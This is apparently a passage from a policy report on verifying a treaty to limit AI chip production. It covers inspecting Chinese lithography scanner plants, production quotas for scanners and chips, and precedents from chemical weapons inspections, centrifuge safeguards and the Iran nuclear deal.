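Some plants will also make both controlled and uncontrolled machines. DIGITIMES reported that SMEE's new range covers lithography systems for making chips on wafers and for advanced packaging. A packaging machine prints much coarser patterns, but both kinds may leave through the same doors in similar crates. Inspectors could tell them apart by checking the lens and light source before workers closed the crate, much as the Americans at Votkinsk looked for one stage of a banned missile.

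Spare parts are the easiest way round the procedure. A toolmaker could ship a lens to one fab, a frame to a second and a laser to a third, each with a plausible repair order, and someone could later combine them. An exchange rule would make this harder. The supplier would release a new lens only after the old one came back or inspectors confirmed its destruction. Fabs need a small stock of spares to avoid long stoppages, so the treaty would have to let them keep some under inspectors' seals. The rule would be impractical for screws and cables, but nobody can build a scanner from those alone.

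### What a toolmaker would want to hide

A scanner plant contains many secrets unrelated to the number of scanners. A competitor's engineer could learn a lot from the arrangement of the lens, the design of the alignment sensors or the order in which workers calibrate the machine. Test results would show how far the toolmaker lagged behind ASML. Shipping records would identify its customers and show which were expanding.

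Baker considers inspecting chipmaking machines directly to check that they build the required features into AI chips. He warns that this might disrupt production and raise stronger concerns about secrecy than inspecting the chips would. Counting machines requires much less information, because inspectors have to recognise a scanner and read its tag but don't need to know how accurately it prints or how its optics work.

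Unlike ASML, a Chinese toolmaker would also fear that inspectors could expose its foreign suppliers. Its machines may contain imported parts that a foreign government would like to block, as the Shenzhen EUV prototype does. An inspector who saw a supplier's label could help the US or Japanese government cut off the supply. The managers of the Shenzhen project would also be unlikely to want foreign inspectors to meet its former ASML engineers.

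Keeping these secrets also conflicts with the parts account, which requires the state to declare its main suppliers. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by giving each supplier a code and keeping the real names in a sealed record that it opened only during an investigation. But the inspectors who visited the lens plant would still know where it was.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspectors have rules for a similar conflict. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* governs challenge inspections, which only specially designated inspectors may carry out. Its managed access provisions let the host protect secrets while inspectors investigate the concern that prompted the inspection. The host may, for example, cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to a number of rooms that they choose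 at random. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires inspectors to consider proposals the host makes at any stage of the inspection for protecting sensitive equipment. Agreements for individual plants specify which areas the inspectors may enter.

Under managed access at a scanner plant, workers might cover each machine, leaving only its tag and outline visible. Inspectors would follow a marked route, count the covered shapes and compare the tags with the entries in the mailbox. They could weigh a crate to check that it contained roughly what the toolmaker had declared. If they suspected that a cover hid two smaller machines or an empty frame, they could choose a covered shape at random and ask the host to uncover part of it.

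The comparison with chemical plants has two weaknesses. First, the convention's confidentiality rules protect equipment that is "not related to chemical weapons", and a chemical plant's secrets usually concern something other than the banned substance, but inspectors at a scanner plant would be counting the scanners, which are the most secret objects there. Second, the rules for challenge inspections are largely untested, because no member state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

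### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Centrifuges are a closer match because they are both an enrichment plant's main secret and the equipment that inspectors worry about. In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology joined the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They wanted credible inspections that would protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators. After two and a half years of study, they settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without warning, but only a limited number of times.

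The participants combined these visits with inspection work outside the halls. The conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that they concluded in February 1983 that this combination would meet the IAEA's objectives while minimising the risk of revealing secrets. They also thought it should apply equally to all holders of the technology, so that no company would have to open its halls while its competitors kept theirs closed.

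Surprise inspections matter because an operator can change an enrichment plant quickly. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a large commercial plant with eight units. If the operator repiped one unit and fed it with low-enriched uranium from the others, the plant could make enough weapons-usable uranium for about 17 bombs in a month. The operator could tell inspectors that the unit was closed for maintenance, and they would need to visit the hall to check.

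Such visits are expensive for both sides, so Goldston and colleagues would use automatic equipment to decide when one was necessary. They suggest, for example, putting remotely monitored seals on the pipe connections that an operator would need to open. If the operator opened an unusual number of them while a unit was supposedly shut down, inspectors would have a reason to go in. Goldston and colleagues warn that the equipment must almost never raise a false alarm.

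Inspectors could use the same combination at a scanner plant. Cameras at the exits and seals on unused assembly bays would operate all the time, and inspectors would enter the assembly hall perhaps six times a year. They could give short notice of these visits without losing much. Some inspections under the IAEA's Additional Protocol require only two hours' notice, which would give a toolmaker time to cover its lenses and turn off its screens, but not to dismantle a half-built scanner and get it past the cameras.

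The project dealt with centrifuge plants, where inspectors see rows of finished machines from the outside. It leaves unsolved the problem of a toolmaker's plant, where machines stand open for months while workers assemble and adjust them, exposing far more of the design. Covers would have to go on and come off without contaminating the optics, and the toolmaker would lose working time at each visit. Six visits a year, with half a day lost at each (an illustrative figure), would add up to three days, which seems tolerable for a plant that takes months to build one scanner.

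### Why China might refuse, and what could persuade it

China is building its own scanners largely because foreign governments used their control over ASML and other vendors to hold back its chip industry. Inspections of the new plants would let foreigners see into an industry meant to free China from that control. Officials in Beijing could reasonably expect any list of suppliers to reach the US Commerce Department. They might also prefer to keep rivals uncertain about how many scanners China could build, whether the number was embarrassingly low or worryingly high.

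Covers and marked routes would protect the machines' design but would not remove these political objections. China would probably want some control over who inspects, and a ban on using what inspectors learned for export controls or lawsuits. China would have trouble enforcing that ban, because it could rarely prove that a new American restriction came from an inspector's report. Collecting less information would be a stronger safeguard. For example, inspectors could confirm that two serial numbers matched without copying either.

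Equal treatment would also matter, so Chinese inspectors would visit foreign toolmakers under the same rules. Because the inspectors would see some of the most advanced toolmaking in the world, the foreign companies would probably object, and their governments would have to overrule them.

The most persuasive offer might be access to foreign machines and parts. China could accept inspectors in return for licences that let ASML service China's existing scanners and Japanese suppliers sell components openly. The toolmaker would then have less reason to hide where its parts came from. American officials who see export controls as their main advantage over China would be reluctant to agree. Chinese planners might doubt that the licences would survive the next US election, and they could point to the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran after leaving the nuclear deal.

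Inspection could be easier to accept if it expanded gradually. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. China might first agree to put serial numbers on its scanners and let inspectors confirm their arrival at fabs, while the toolmaker's plant stayed closed to them. Later it could allow cameras at the plant's exits, and then visits to the assembly hall. A chip treaty could also copy an incentive that the IAEA offers. Once the agency is confident that a state with an Additional Protocol has no undeclared nuclear facilities, it relaxes its inspections at the declared ones.

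The drawback of starting slowly is that the plant keeps building scanners in the meantime. Until inspectors watched its exits, they would have to rely on the toolmaker's own count of how many it had built.

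## Would production quotas be easier to verify?

A production quota would make a violation easier to recognise, but inspectors would still need nearly the same count of tools. Under the inspections described so far, a state could build as many chipmaking tools as it liked, provided it declared each one, whereas a quota would set a maximum. The MIRI draft would allow a cap on AI chips but sets no numerical limit on the machines that make them. The closest precedent for limiting the manufacture of machines is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

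### Four kinds of quota

| Quota | What inspectors must count | What would escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners built per year | Every scanner that each plant finishes | Scanners from a hidden plant, and faster models |
| Key components built per year | Every projection lens, including imports and spares | Lenses from a hidden workshop, and scanners with other optics |
| Total installed capacity | Every scanner in every fab, and its speed | Hidden scanners, and upgrades that nobody reports |
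| Ban on one class, such as EUV | Nothing, but they must look for a single example | A hidden prototype, and whatever the permitted classes can do |

A limit on scanners built per year would be the simplest quota to verify, because inspectors at a toolmaker's plant would already record each new machine. But it would not cover the several hundred immersion scanners that China already owns. It would also not cover imported or rebuilt machines unless the treaty included them.

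A limit on lenses would also cover scanners assembled outside the toolmaker's plant, but a state could use lenses allowed for repairs to build extra scanners. Suppose it may make 20 lenses a year for new scanners and three more for repairs. If no lens broke, after five years it would have 15 spares, enough for 15 extra scanners. The treaty would therefore have to cap the stock of spares as well as each year's production.

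A limit on installed capacity would apply to the combined speed of all the scanners in the country, old and new, foreign and domestic. This kind of quota fits the treaty's purpose best but demands the most from inspectors, who would have to find every machine and agree with the host on how fast each one runs. Scher and colleagues cite a similar limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by displacement, a measure of their size, and obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships.

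Unlike a quota, a ban on one class of scanner can be verified without a running total. One confirmed EUV scanner would prove a violation, and the state would have no permitted EUV scanners to hide it among. The treaty would have to specify whether loose parts or a research machine like the Shenzhen prototype count. The larger problem is that an EUV ban would not affect China's current AI chip production, which relies on DUV scanners. A worldwide ban would shut TSMC's most advanced production lines, and a ban only on China would make permanent the disadvantage that China is spending heavily to escape.

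### What a fixed number adds

Any machine above the quota would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a scanner was making processors for cars or for AI. A buyer that lied about which chips it planned to make, as SMIC reportedly did, would gain nothing, because its tools would count toward the quota either way.

A quota also makes an undeclared scanner harder to excuse. If inspectors find one and the state was only required to declare its scanners, it can apologise for a clerical error and add the scanner to its list. But if the state has already built its full quota, adding the scanner amounts to admitting a violation.

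None of this helps inspectors find an undeclared machine. In the earlier example, a toolmaker built 24 scanners and the state declared 20, which would appear to comply with a quota of 20. The quota might even make concealment more likely, because a state that wanted 24 scanners could no longer declare them all without breaking the limit.

A hidden plant would defeat the quota. Baker found that an early nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The states concerned did not get nuclear weapons that way, because other countries discovered the programmes or the states gave them up first. Inspectors of chipmaking tools might have less time, since a scanner can start making chips soon after a fab installs it.

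### Faster scanners and idle factories

A limit on the number of scanners doesn't limit what they produce. Suppose that a state may have 50 scanners and each prints 150 wafers an hour. If the toolmaker raises the speed to 200, the fleet's output changes as follows (all figures are illustrative):

50 × 150 = 7,500 wafers an hour

50 × 200 = 10,000 wafers an hour

The state gains a third more output without adding a scanner, which is equivalent to adding about 17 scanners of the old type. A new toolmaker could plausibly achieve this increase, because ASML's machines already print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The fab's other tools would have to keep up, but a quota on scanners wouldn't stop the state from buying more of those other tools.

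The MIRI draft might also slow this kind of progress because it restricts research that advances AI chipmaking, which could include work on faster scanners. But a toolmaker improves its machines through many small adjustments, and inspectors would struggle to tell research from ordinary repairs. A capacity quota would address the problem more directly, since it would allow fewer scanners as their speed rose.

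A limit on output also leaves the factory's capacity intact. Suppose a plant can build 100 scanners a year but a quota holds it to 50. If the state leaves the treaty, the plant can double its output without new construction.

If assembly takes six months, as in the earlier illustration, the first extra scanners from a surge would reach fabs no sooner than that, so other states would have some warning. They would have less if the toolmaker had kept half-finished machines or a stock of lenses. The treaty could therefore also limit the plant's size. At that assembly time, a plant needs 50 assembly bays to build 100 scanners a year but only 25 to build 50, so inspectors could require the owner to dismantle the other 25. A private toolmaker would be unlikely to pay to keep them idle anyway, but a state might.

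### Iran's limits on making centrifuges

The Iran deal shows how much detail such a rule needs. Its *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set a ten-year limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges running at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran could replace a failed centrifuge with a stored one of the same type only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

Iran could not make new IR-1 centrifuges while it had more than 500 in storage. If the stock fell to 500 or below, Iran could resume production to keep the stock at that level, but no faster than the average monthly rate at which its centrifuges were failing. It therefore could not raise production by claiming a larger need.

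While the deal worked, inspectors could check these limits. In early 2018 the IAEA (2018) reported that Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed at the plant and had taken 20 out of storage to replace failed or damaged ones.

A similar rule for scanners would allow only replacements. If China had 300 immersion scanners and each lasted 30 years, about ten would wear out in an average year, so China could build about ten replacements, half of what Shanghai Aishengna plans for 2027. The rule would have to require each replacement to be the same type, as Iran's did, or it could be faster than the old machine. The rule would also need a different test of failure. A centrifuge that crashes is usually beyond repair, but a fab can keep a scanner running by changing its parts, so a worn-out scanner may still work. It would be safer to permit a new scanner only after inspectors had watched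 an old one being destroyed.

The limits on advanced centrifuges were to loosen in stages. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors. After the tenth year it could make complete machines at the same rate. It had to store them above ground at Natanz under continuous monitoring until it needed them.

Leaving out the rotors let Iran's factories keep working without producing usable centrifuges. It also meant that by the end of the tenth year Iran could have had 400 IR-6s that were complete except for their rotors. The equivalent for scanners would be frames without projection lenses, which would be harmless only while inspectors could account for the lenses.

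Iran soon announced a plant that could supply the missing rotors. Dehghanpisheh (2018), in *Iran builds new centrifuge rotor factory*, reported for Reuters that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said it could make rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day. Iran had built the plant during the negotiations but did not start it until the supreme leader gave the order. If Salehi's figure was right, the plant could make a year's allowance of 200 rotors in less than four days, and rotors for all 400 waiting machines in a week.

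Salehi said building the plant did not violate the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Escalates Rhetoric on Iran*. The deal's text supports him, because it limits how many centrifuges Iran may make and for what purpose, but not the size of its factories. The association thought Iran was probably reminding other governments how fast it could expand if the deal collapsed. The United States had withdrawn from the deal two months earlier.

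The deal also had to account for better centrifuges. Salehi claimed that an IR-6 could do ten separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year, while an IR-1 does about one. At those rates, 506 IR-6s would match all 5,060 IR-1s, although the Arms Control Association noted that an IR-6 would achieve less when connected to others in a cascade. The deal therefore set separate limits for each model. It listed eight types of centrifuge that Iran could build or test, and for ten years Iran needed approval from a commission of the deal's parties before building a prototype of any new type. During those years, Iran also could not use other enrichment methods, such as lasers. A scanner quota would need a similar clause, or a toolmaker could switch to a machine that stamps patterns into the resist instead of projecting them.

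For the eleventh to thirteenth years, the parties planned to work out Iran's installed capacity from measurements. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) sets out the method. The IAEA would choose a cascade at random. Iran would run it for nine hours to let it settle and then collect its output for three more, and both sides would weigh and analyse the uranium. They would repeat the test with the gas flowing 15 percent faster and 15 percent slower than normal, and measure again every eight months.

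Inspectors could measure a scanner in much the same way, by choosing one at random and timing it over a few hundred wafers. The owner would have an incentive to run it slowly, because a lower measured speed would entitle the state to more machines. Iran would have had the same incentive, because it specified the normal speed and gas flow itself, though inspectors could check that it used the same arrangement in ordinary production. With scanners, inspectors could use the daily totals from a monitoring device to detect a machine that ran faster before and after the test.

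Nobody knows how well the later rules would have worked. The limit on advanced centrifuges was due to begin in January 2024, almost three years after inspectors lost access to the workshops. The measurements were due to start in 2026. By then, older UN resolutions on Iran applied again, as the IAEA's governing board noted in a resolution quoted in the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

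The limits in the Iran deal would have expired even if everyone had kept to it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) found that Iran's long-term plan apparently left it free to expand after the thirteenth year. That would be a serious flaw in a quota on scanners, because a machine built in the first year after the quota expired could still be making chips 30 years later.

### Chips for cars and phones

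The hardest part of a quota would be agreeing on the number, because immersion DUV scanners also make chips for cars, phones and household electronics. Governments faced a similar problem when Japan and the Netherlands prepared to join American export controls. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told the South China Morning Post that the biggest sticking point was probably which kind of lithography machine to restrict. Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research warned that further limits on DUV equipment could reduce China's output of older types of chip.

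A quota that limits AI chips but spares civil industry would be hard to set. In the low case of the earlier estimate, one immersion scanner makes 170,000 large AI chips a year. Nine would make about 1.5 million, close to Huawei's target for 2026. If China had 300 immersion scanners, nine would be 3 percent of them. A quota low enough to keep Huawei from its target would therefore shut down nearly all of China's civil production on these machines. If the quota left enough for civil industry, China could reach the target by reassigning a few scanners, without building any. The supply of memory and of the other machines needed for AI chips might still slow it down.

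A narrower quota would count only the more capable scanners. For export controls, the American Enterprise Institute proposes thresholds based on measurable features such as wavelength, overlay, lens aperture and the use of immersion, so that officials need not rely on what a buyer says it will make. A treaty could use the same features and exempt dry scanners. This would protect production of the simplest civil chips, but not of those that need immersion. SMIC has reportedly tried using a 28 nm scanner to make 7 nm chips, so a threshold that covered every scanner useful for making AI chips would also cover many that make ordinary chips.

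Alternatively, the treaty could exempt scanners in fabs that make only civil chips. Inspectors would then have to check what those fabs were making, and a quota was supposed to avoid such judgements about purpose. The MIRI draft has the same difficulty. It restricts sales of equipment for making AI chips but leaves member states free to trade equipment for other advanced chips among themselves. Since the same scanner can make both kinds of chip, a toolmaker could describe it as equipment for phone chips. The draft leaves the full list of restricted equipment to an annex that does not yet exist.

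### Limiting tools or finished chips

A cap on finished AI chips would avoid most of the harm to civil industry. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council set one each year, high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth but too low for a state to build up a stockpile. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The cap would also cover any extra chips that came from improvements in production. For example, if a fab's yield rose from 20 to 40 percent, it would make twice as many good chips with the same scanners.

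Chips are much harder to count, though, because there are so many more of them. A state could also stop production just before they became recognisable as AI chips. Manufacturers add high-bandwidth memory, the clearest sign of an AI chip, during packaging, so a warehouse of bare processors would lack it, much as Iran's centrifuges would have lacked rotors. That is a good reason to begin monitoring when the fab makes the processor, as the draft does.

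Hidden equipment also matters for longer than hidden chips, which is why Scher and colleagues want stricter rules for equipment. A hidden stock of 170,000 chips would go out of date within a few years, but one hidden scanner, even at the low rate, could make that many every year, or 5.1 million over 30 years.

A cap on chip production also leaves the factories in place. Suppose a state could make ten million AI chips a year, but the treaty capped it at one million. If it left the treaty, it could make ten years' allowance in a single year. MIRI is especially worried about this kind of withdrawal. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether. Even then, inspectors would have to watch the fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip.

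A treaty could combine a generous limit on scanners with a tight one on AI chips. The scanner limit would restrict how fast a state could expand chip production after withdrawing, and the chip limit would restrict what it made while it remained in the treaty. Inspectors would have to keep both counts, and neither would include a plant they didn't know about.

The MIRI draft would require approval of each equipment sale instead of setting a quota. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council, and both would have to approve a sale. Washington could therefore block every scanner Aishengna tried to sell to SMIC, and Beijing could block an American toolmaker's sale to an American fab. A fixed quota would avoid a dispute over every machine, but the two countries would first have to agree on how many scanners China's civil industry needs.
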